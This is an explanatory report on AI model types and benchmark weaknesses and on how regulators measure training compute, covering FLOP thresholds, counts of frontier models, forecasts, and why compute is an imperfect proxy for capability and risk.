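Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models. The most common were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. An AI model classified the errors, though a second model put the share at 72%. The figure also depends on the choice of questions and may not hold in ordinary use, because 58% of the questions included a picture and the researchers kept only those that at least one model had got wrong during development.

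Other results from the test also suggest that vision is a particular weakness. People did best on the visual questions and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on vision. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score on the strict measure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for visual ones. Generating more text helps when a model can work through a problem in words, but it cannot recover a detail the model misread in the picture. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

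### Language models against specialists on tables

Much of the analytical AI in business works on tables, with a row for each customer or loan and a column for each fact about them. The usual specialist model is gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Language models have an advantage when a business has no labeled data, because they can make a prediction from a plain description of the row. The practical question is how many labeled rows a specialist model needs to overtake them.

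*Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (Ding, 2026) reports tests by 126 students of two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and mini, on 18 business tables. The language models' error does not depend on the number of labeled rows, while a trained model's error falls as rows are added, so Ding looked for the number of rows at which the trained model's error drops below the language model's. Trained models overtook the best language-model setup in 86% of comparisons, using only the labels already in the dataset. Where the crossover could be observed directly, it typically came at about 6% of the available training rows. However, GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and the tests used its smaller versions.

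A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, still lost to simple methods that are decades old when Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested it in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*. They gave it a complete set of labeled rows in a prompt and asked it to label new ones without tools. To find out why it lost, they mixed the columns of each table into a larger or smaller number of new columns. Claude was the only one of nine methods that got worse as columns were added. With about 16 or more columns, it did no better on most tables than always guessing the most common label.

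Claude had difficulty combining many columns into one prediction, but it could read the table. When the researchers put the correct answer in one column among as many as 60 others, Claude found and copied it.

They also showed that some apparent successes came from memorized data. They removed every example of one class from the labeled rows, so a method learning only from the prompt would have no evidence that the class existed. Claude still labeled the missing class almost perfectly in two well-known datasets, on iris flowers and breast cancer, evidently because both were in its training data. Older studies that tested language models on well-known tables without such a check may have overstated the models' ability.

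The most recent comparison, by Zhang and colleagues in October 2026, had similar results. The best language model in their tests, GPT-6 Luna, scored 62.5 at classifying rows, while boosted trees trained on all the available data scored 80.0. Specialist models matched or beat every language model once they had about 64 labeled rows. These studies do not cover the largest models of late 2026, so the number of rows needed may have changed. But most lenders, insurers and hospitals would have far more than 64.

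### Foundation models that predict, and forecasts made by generating

TabPFN, a transformer from the German company Prior Labs, now competes with boosted trees. It resembles a language model in its training but not in its output. Developers pre-train it on a huge collection of artificial tables. A program generates each table by choosing random cause-and-effect rules that link its columns, and the model learns to predict missing labels from the labeled rows. Given a real table, it then predicts the unknown labels in one pass, with no further training, much as a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

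The first version of TabPFN handled about 1,000 rows. TabPFN-3 can take up to a million, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026). Its developers report in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that models of this type have overtaken boosted trees on standard benchmarks of small and medium-sized tables. The review *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) agrees about such tables but finds that trees and other methods are as good or better elsewhere, for example when the data change over time.

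TabPFN fits the usual definition of a foundation model, since one round of broad training prepares it for tasks as different as diagnosing patients and scoring borrowers. But its standard output is a class or a number, which makes it analytical. Versions before TabPFN-3 were also small, with fewer than 30 million parameters, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. Broad pre-training is therefore not a reliable sign that a model is generative or large.

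Weather forecasting offers the opposite combination. GenCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, is a diffusion model, like many image generators. It turns random noise into a global weather map for 12 hours ahead, guided by the two most recent maps. It then uses the new map to generate the next one, and 30 such steps make a 15-day forecast.

Running the model again with different noise gives another possible forecast. If a storm reaches a city in 12 of 40 runs, forecasters can put the risk at 30%. A model trained to give a single best estimate would tend to average the possibilities. If a storm might pass either north or south of a city, the average could be a weak storm directly overhead, which is unlikely to happen.

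*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) compared the GenCast model with the leading conventional weather forecasting system, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs. GenCast was more accurate on 97.4% of 1,320 measures and produced a full set of forecasts in eight minutes. Google DeepMind's later model FGN, described in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), is also probabilistic. Both models are generative in the statistical sense, but people use their output as a forecast.

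### Agents

An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses actions, carries them out through tools such as a web browser or a database, and uses the results to choose the next one. A lending agent might read an application, request a missing payslip, run the bank's credit model, write to the applicant and record a refusal in the bank's files.

The agent's work includes both generative and analytical tasks. Writing the letter is generative. Choosing the next tool means selecting from fixed options, and Geuter and colleagues list this as a typical job for a decision model. Recording the refusal fits neither description well. It involves a prediction and a few words of text, but it matters because it changes the applicant's position.

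An agent can also contain both kinds of model. One system that Di and colleagues tested uses a language model to interpret a request and SAM 3, an analytical model, to outline the object. On requests that take some reasoning to interpret, the stronger version of this system scored 62.5. Nano Banana 2, a single generative model that does the same job by drawing the answer directly, scored 70.3.

Tools also change what a test measures. Garnelo and Czarnecki barred Claude from running code to study the model rather than the software around it. With code, an agent could train boosted trees on the table and report their predictions. Those predictions would come from an analytical model built by a generative one, and the 16-column limit would no longer apply.

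### Dividing tasks instead of models

The distinction between generative and analytical AI is easier to apply to tasks than to models. Predicting whether a loan applicant will default is an analytical task, even if a chatbot does it instead of a logistic regression, because there are two possible answers and the bank can eventually check which was right. Writing a letter to explain a refusal is a generative task, because many different letters would be acceptable. The same language model can do both, so calling it generative gives little indication of what a bank uses it for.

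Outputs are also a good guide to whether a model is generating or analysing, if they are judged by their purpose rather than their file format. Vision Banana's yellow skateboard is a new picture, but software reads it as a label for every pixel. GenCast's maps show weather that has not happened, and forecasters estimate the risk of an event by counting the maps that show it. Both outputs are used for analysis, although generative models produced them.

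## How is training compute measured, and how many models exceed the thresholds?

Laws on frontier AI mostly rely on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The EU uses 10²³ FLOP as part of its test for general-purpose models and presumes that those above 10²⁵ carry systemic risk, while US state laws on frontier models use 10²⁶. The highest of these thresholds is a thousand times the lowest.

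### Why scale became the usual test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the reasons for using compute. The Commission approved their content in July 2025 and adopted the final text, C(2025) 7719, on 19 November. Officials did not think it feasible to list every ability that makes a model general-purpose, and they wanted a test that developers could easily check. Compute is usually proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so lawmakers can set one threshold instead of two.

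A developer can also estimate training compute in advance, from the planned size of the model and its dataset or from the chips it has reserved. EU law uses such estimates by requiring a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, even if training has not finished. The model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists.

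Compute has also tended to rise with capability. In 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, showed that a language model's average loss on the next token fell smoothly as parameters, data and compute increased. The loss followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute reduced it by roughly the same percentage. Developers could train a series of small models, extend the curve, and predict the loss of a much larger model before training it. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised these findings, concluding that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion. These results encouraged companies to invest in very large training runs and gave regulators a reason to treat compute as a rough sign of ability, though the guidelines call it "an imperfect proxy".

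### Estimating compute from the model's design

For many language models, two numbers are enough for a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations needed per parameter for each token in training. To make a prediction, the network multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. The training software then passes information back through the network to work out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more.

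A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 63 times the EU's threshold for general-purpose models but below its 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. With the same data, the model would need about 111 billion parameters to reach 10²⁵.

Repeated data count each time the model trains on them. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters that trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, or about 10 trillion tokens in total, which took about 1.5 × 10²³ floating-point operations. Another model in the guidelines had 600 million parameters, fewer than the billion mentioned in the Act's recital, but it also passed 10²³ because it trained on 36 trillion tokens.

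The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network. Suppose a model has 700 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for any one token. Over 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations if we count all the parameters and 3.6 × 10²⁴ if we count only those used for each token. The second figure is the better estimate because unused parameters add no computation, and it puts the model below the 10²⁵ threshold.

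### Estimating compute from the chips

The other method uses the hardware and needs no information about the model's design:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can theoretically perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, which is below 100% because chips spend some of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

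Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about that of Nvidia's H100, and the developer achieves 40% utilisation. The total is 10⁴ × (7.8 × 10⁶) × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. This run would cross the EU's systemic-risk threshold after 29 days.

Developers can measure utilisation, but outsiders usually have to guess. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes a range of 20% to 60%, based on past training runs. Over that range, the total for the same 10,000 chips varies from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 4.7 × 10²⁵.

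The hardware method works for any kind of network. The European Commission applied it to an image generator whose developer had reported 200,000 hours of use on Nvidia's older A100 chips. Using a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and 50% utilisation, the Commission calculated a total of about 10²³ operations, which is the threshold for general-purpose models. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

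Numerical precision also complicates the measurement. Chips work faster when they store numbers with fewer digits, and an H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Under the guidelines, every operation counts equally whatever its precision, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training and runs the same chips for the same time at the same utilisation will report about twice as much compute.

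### What counts towards the total

Both formulas describe a single training run, but a finished model is usually the product of several. The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines apply it to common cases as follows:

| Activity | Does it count towards the 10²⁵ line? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes |
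| Fine-tuning and other post-training that changes the parameters | Yes |
| Generating training data that the developer keeps private | Yes, including samples it later discards |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the new model reuses | Yes |
| Generating training data that anyone can access | No |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
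| Training a larger "parent" model for distillation | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers during reinforcement learning | No |

The rule on discarded samples covers a common technique. A developer might have a model write 100 solutions to a problem and train on the best ten. All 100 count toward training compute, because the developer had to generate them all to find those ten.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, shows how much the exclusions can matter. Suppose a parent model with 200 billion parameters used 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in its own training and then writes 10 trillion tokens of private text. Generating each token takes only the two forward operations per parameter, so the text takes 2 × (200 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a new model with 30 billion parameters on that text takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴. The new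 model's official total is 5.8 × 10²⁴, below the systemic-risk threshold. If the parent's training counted as well, the total would be 2.4 × 10²⁵.

The rules for the 10²³ threshold are narrower. Developers count only compute that directly updates the model's parameters, so they exclude compute used to generate synthetic data.

Developers may estimate training compute by any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. The margin matters most near a threshold, such as 10²⁵. If a developer reports 9 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. If it reports less than about 7.7 × 10²⁴, the true figure is below 10²⁵, provided the estimate is within the margin.

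### How many models are above each line?

No public register lists every model's training compute, so the best counts come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains a database of AI models. Its researchers apply the two formulas when developers have published enough information and make rougher estimates otherwise.

The number of models above 10²³ has risen quickly. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* found two in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, along with 94 more that it could not confirm. In May 2025, Epoch AI put the number at 324 or more.

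GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first known model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above this threshold and another 22 that were probably below it but might be above. Epoch AI labels nine of the 33 estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative.

Many of the weaker estimates come from benchmark scores. The researchers plotted scores against compute for models whose training was well documented, then used the curve to estimate the compute of models whose developers had kept it secret. When tested on models with known totals, the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese open-weight model whose true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, and so would have wrongly placed it above the EU's threshold. Such estimates are useful for counting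 models, but they cannot be evidence that compute predicts capability, because they assume that it does.

Some cases are close even with good information. The start-up Inflection reported training Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10²⁴, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. The researchers listed it at 10²⁵ anyway, because it outperformed the company's previous model, which had used that much compute.

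Far fewer models have passed 10²⁶. The mid-2025 list has two: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, as the largest known training run. That makes at least three, but the real number at the end of 2026 is very likely higher, because leading developers have published less about their training in recent years and the mid-2025 list predates GPT-5 and later models.

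Nearly all the models trained with the most compute are generative. In an earlier survey, Epoch AI found only one non-generative vision model near the frontier of compute, Google's ViT-22B. For the mid-2025 list, the researchers also looked for audio, biology and game-playing models above 10²⁵ and found none. They included three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, on speculative grounds, but no image generators. Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, reportedly used less than 10²³, which is below even the EU's indicative threshold for general-purpose models. A threshold of 10²⁵ therefore separates generative from analytical AI fairly well at present, although it does not depend on what a model outputs.

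### Forecasts and what happened

Two groups published forecasts in spring 2025. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the total computing power available for AI. They assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold each year, a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4 and the historical rate of 6.3. They allotted 40% of it to training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027, and divided that among large and small models in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions, such as the share of the year's training compute that the largest model would use.

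Epoch AI started from the largest training run instead. Its researchers projected spending on that run, chip performance per dollar and training time, then used past data to estimate how many other models would come close to it in compute. The table compares both forecasts with the figures available from Epoch's data. Epoch's forecasts are for the start of the following year, which is effectively the same date.

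| Threshold and date | Kumar and Manning: median (90% range) | Epoch AI: median | Known from Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵, end of 2024 | 23 (18–27) | – | 24 |
| Above 10²⁵, end of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | – | 33 by mid-2025 |
| Above 10²⁶, end of 2025 | 7 (3–11) | About 10 | At least 3 |
| Above 10²⁶, end of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | About 30 | No full count |
| Above 10²⁷, end of 2026 | 2 (0–5) | – | None by September |

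The forecast for 10²⁵ has held up well so far. By the middle of 2025, the count had already passed the bottom of the range forecast for the end of that year. The close match for 2024 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kumar and Manning set the size of that year's largest model from the real data. Their calculation for 2020 to 2023 is a better test, and the actual counts fell within its 90% range every time, although some were near the edges.

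The number of known models above the 10²⁶ threshold is below both medians for 2025. Secrecy can explain some of the gap, because a model counts as known only if its developer publishes details or outsiders can make a reasonable estimate. Benchmark scores are a poor guide for estimating the training compute of models that reason at length before answering.

The largest runs may also have grown more slowly than expected. Epoch AI's median forecast assumed growth of 4.6-fold a year. Starting from Grok-3 in February 2025, that rate would have produced a run of about 2 × 10²⁷ a year later, four times the size of the largest known run in September 2026. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that leading companies were using a lot of computing power on experiments to find better training methods before committing to long runs. It also notes that Grok 4, which trained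 on more data than any earlier model, was not clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Such experiments still improve the models, but under the EU's rules the compute they use does not count towards the threshold.

It is too early to say which explanation matters more, and the companies hold the data that would settle it. The similarity between the two forecasts is also weaker evidence than it appears, because both rely on Epoch's database of notable models. The forecasts diverge later. For the start of 2028, Epoch's median is 80 models above 10²⁶, while Kumar and Manning's is 47. Epoch's median for 2030 is 235, with alternative scenarios of 61 and 528 that depend mainly on how much companies invest and how many of them compete at the frontier.

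These figures are not forecasts of how many models a law will cover, partly because some Chinese models may never go on sale in the EU or the United States. Epoch counts only models with their own large training run, so it treats the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, as one model. The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model with 70 billion parameters described above, that would be 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Epoch's database also misses many smaller models, and its researchers warn that for thresholds well below the frontier, the real number may be four times their projection.

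### Why a fixed line catches more models each year

The 10²⁵ threshold is fixed, but training runs are getting larger. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run will be ten times the size of today's in about 17 months, and a hundred times in less than three years. By then, many more companies will be able to afford a run as large as today's record. The supply of chips is also growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months.

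In a typical future year, Kumar and Manning expect about seven new models within a factor of 3 of the largest training run, about 15 within a factor of 10, and about 22 within a factor of 30, so each further factor of roughly 3 adds about seven models. If the largest run grows fourfold in a year, a fixed threshold falls another factor of four below it, and eight or nine more new models exceed the threshold than the year before. The median forecasts for the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold fit this pattern, with 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The cumulative total rises faster, reaching 165 in 2028, because models that exceeded the threshold in earlier years still count.

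A relative threshold changes with the size of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could identify the largest existing model at the start of each quarter and cover any model trained that quarter with at least a tenth as much compute. They expect this rule to cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Epoch AI's database uses a simpler relative definition, counting a model as frontier if it was among the top ten by training compute when it came out.

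The forecast of 14 to 16 models is uncertain, with a 90% range of 7 to 35 for 2028. It is steady partly because the method assumes that the spread of models below the largest one stays roughly the same. The actual number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

A single large model can also move a relative threshold abruptly. Before Grok-3, the largest training run in Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵, so a threshold of one-tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10²⁴. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10²⁵. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10²⁵, would have been well above the threshold before Grok-3 and below it afterward, despite being no less capable. Developers would also have trouble planning ahead, because the threshold would depend on their competitors'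 training runs, which are often secret.

When President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the 10²⁶ threshold, no model on the market had reached it. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation in August 2026, Michelle Lopes Maldonado argues that a threshold meant for a handful of systems is on course to cover a couple of hundred. She thinks this imposes unnecessary costs on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and wants Congress to commission a regularly updated definition based on dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI says, more neutrally, that regulators will need either more staff or a threshold that changes with the technology. The EU allows for the second option, because the Commission can change its 10²⁵ threshold.

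The argument for a fixed threshold is that a model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after larger models are released, but a relative threshold could eventually exempt new models with that ability. Better training methods strengthen this argument because they allow later models to do more with the same compute. Published estimates of this gain range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, so a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2028 should be considerably more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023. A relative threshold makes more sense if the main concern is new abilities that nobody has studied yet, since these are most likely to appear first in the largest models.

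## How well does training compute track what a model can do?

Lawmakers set compute thresholds to find models that could cause serious harm. They cannot measure harm before a model exists, so they use training compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. Even supporters of thresholds accept that both proxies are imprecise. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls compute "a crude proxy" for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm to society.

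### From compute to capability to risk

The link between compute and capability rests on the scaling laws described earlier, which let developers predict a model's average loss from its training compute. But loss only measures how well a model predicts text, and particular abilities do not improve at the same rate. For example, if a model must get all ten steps of a task right, raising its success rate on each step from 80% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole task from 11% to 60%. A developer can therefore forecast the loss accurately without foreseeing what the finished model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) supports thresholds but acknowledges "occasional surprising leaps" in performance.

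Compute is also a better guide within one type of model than across types. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and speculatively estimates 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks, but if both estimates are right, only o1 exceeds the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk.

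Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect more capable models to be riskier. Many abilities have both good and harmful uses. For example, a model that is better at finding software flaws is more useful to an attacker. People also use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so their failures can do more harm.

But risk also depends on things that training compute cannot reflect. A developer might offer a model only through its own website, with filters and monitoring, or publish the weights for anyone to download and modify, and the training compute would be the same either way. Some risks also begin to rise with scale far below 10²⁵ operations. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) cites research showing that larger models produce more toxic text and are more likely to leak private information they have memorised.

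### The same ability for less compute

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given ability with less training compute, through better network designs, training methods and data. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Anson Ho calculates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that this improvement corresponds to a two- to fivefold efficiency gain per year.

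Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, and the compute needed for it falls threefold a year. After about 25 months, a developer could produce the ability with less compute than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. After three years, it would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 1/27 of a 10²⁶ threshold. The cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier example could perform that many operations in 11 days, compared with 289 days for 10²⁶.

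The true rate could be much lower or higher than threefold a year. Including margins of error, published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, a much wider range than the one given earlier. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and arrives at about 2.5-fold. The table applies these rates to the same dangerous ability.

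| Annual efficiency gain | Basis | Training compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Bottom of Ho's range | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli's pooled estimate | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3-fold | The worked example | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 10²³ |
| 50-fold | Top of Ho's range | 8 × 10²⁰ |

The estimates differ so much because the data are poor. One common method is to pick a benchmark score, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measure how quickly that minimum falls. Few models have both a known training compute and a score on the same long-lived benchmark, so a handful of points can determine the estimated rate. The result also depends on how researchers combine the rates for different scores. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its headline figure from a weighted average, but the median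 rate is only about 16× per year. Most estimates also leave out much of the improvement from post-training.

A single annual rate may be misleading in any case, because some improvements save more compute in large models than in small ones. One is the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. The study attributes most of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to transformers and a better balance between parameters and training data. If that is right, much of the measured progress came from using these two ideas in larger models, and small models gained less than the annual rates suggest. The evidence is indirect, since the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations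 and the conclusions concern models at 10²³.

Ho accepts part of this explanation but thinks better data mattered at least as much. The difference matters for thresholds because improvements that work only at large scale mostly help companies whose models are already above them, while better data can help a developer whose model is well below them.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a smaller model on a parent model's answers. This saves compute because those answers are more useful training material than ordinary web pages, so the smaller model needs less data. DistilBERT, an early example distilled from the language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI.

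Ho's 2026 assessment is that distillation can bring a developer close to the broad abilities of a leading model with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The savings can be larger for a single skill. DeepSeek, for instance, distilled R1 into a series of smaller models from the Qwen family:

| Model | Parameters used per token | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
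|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's ability in mathematics but did little better on the science questions than the 25% expected from guessing. Distilled models also tend to be weaker at recalling facts, so a benchmark that tests their strengths can make them look closer in ability to the original model than they are.

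The transfer itself takes little compute. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on that much text takes 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹), or about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations, which is less than 1% of the EU's 10²³ threshold.

A developer cannot distil an ability until some parent model has it, so regulators who examine the largest models should get some warning of what smaller ones will soon be able to do. But they may not know who will build the smaller models, because the parent can belong to another company. Anthropic, for example, has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models.

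### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, post-training, including reinforcement learning, usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of for a language model was 14%. They recommended leaving post-training out of the count of training compute, although they knew it could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in that compute. The established scaling laws did not cover post-training, and tracking every later round of fine-tuning seemed impractical.

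Developers have since put far more effort into post-training. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased pre-training compute about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and another tenfold for GPT-4.5, which it soon retired. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

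Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that $2.6 million of reinforcement learning raised its Pro model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, from 58.4 to 72.6. If a chip-hour costs $2 and the chips have the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, that budget buys about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a fifth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 2% of 10²⁶.

The best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning seems to grow with the size of the model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that it rose from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to 28% for models with 680 million. These models are tiny by current standards, and the pattern may not hold for larger ones. But at 28%, a count of pre-training compute alone would miss more than a quarter of the total.

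The EU avoids that error by including reinforcement learning in its compute total. But it counts every operation equally, whether used for pre-training or reinforcement learning, although the two may add very different amounts of ability. Ho notes that developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to estimate a reliable trend.

### More computing at the time of use

Inference compute can make a model more capable without changing its parameters. A user can let the model reason for longer, or have it make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model solves a type of programming problem 5% of the time and an automatic test can recognise a correct solution. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Longer reasoning can also raise the success rate, and it sharply raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the mathematical tasks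 in Humanity's First Exam without further training.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or makes repeated attempts. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. But *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cautions that a GPT-4-level model might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute, because returns level off until researchers find better methods.

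Cost is another limit, since the user pays for every attempt. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* acknowledges that hard new tasks often need expensive inference, but argues that the cost of any fixed ability falls quickly. The best estimate Tadepalli found is that the inference compute needed for a given score on GPQA's hardest questions falls about 3.2-fold a year, not counting improvements in chips. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $30 in three years. An ability that only well-funded users can afford may therefore become widely available without any new training run above a threshold. Epoch AI also reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

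*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues for a regulatory measure that includes inference compute. Such a measure would be hard to apply because inference compute, unlike training compute, depends on how each customer uses the model, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a rule that would cover both models pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and smaller models run with a large amount of inference. Ansari found that the EU's threshold, the 2023 US executive order and the UK's voluntary approach all attach duties to training and none to inference.

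### Why biological models had a separate threshold

President Biden's executive order set a main threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the letters of DNA and the chains of amino acids that make up proteins. A model can learn to predict these sequences much as a language model predicts text, and a scientist can then use it to design new ones. The fear is that someone could use the same ability to design a toxin or a more dangerous virus.

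A chatbot is trained on cookery, law, programming and thousands of other subjects. A biological model is trained on only one, so it can reach specialist ability with a small fraction of the compute. By the usual formula, a model with 7 billion parameters would cross 10²³ operations after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. Under a single threshold of 10²⁶, its developer could have used nearly a thousand times as much compute before having to report anything. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended both thresholds.

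The EU's 10²³ test for general-purpose models would not normally cover a model that only produces protein sequences. In 2023, Toner and Fist left open how frontier rules should treat narrow scientific models, which could pose serious risks if advanced but otherwise have little in common with chatbots. A lower threshold for one field is a partial answer, because lawmakers must identify the dangerous fields in advance and choose a separate threshold for each.

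### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

Researchers disagree about whether and how to use a measure as imperfect as training compute. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some consider compute thresholds desirable if governments design them well, others would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and others would use them only alongside other measures.

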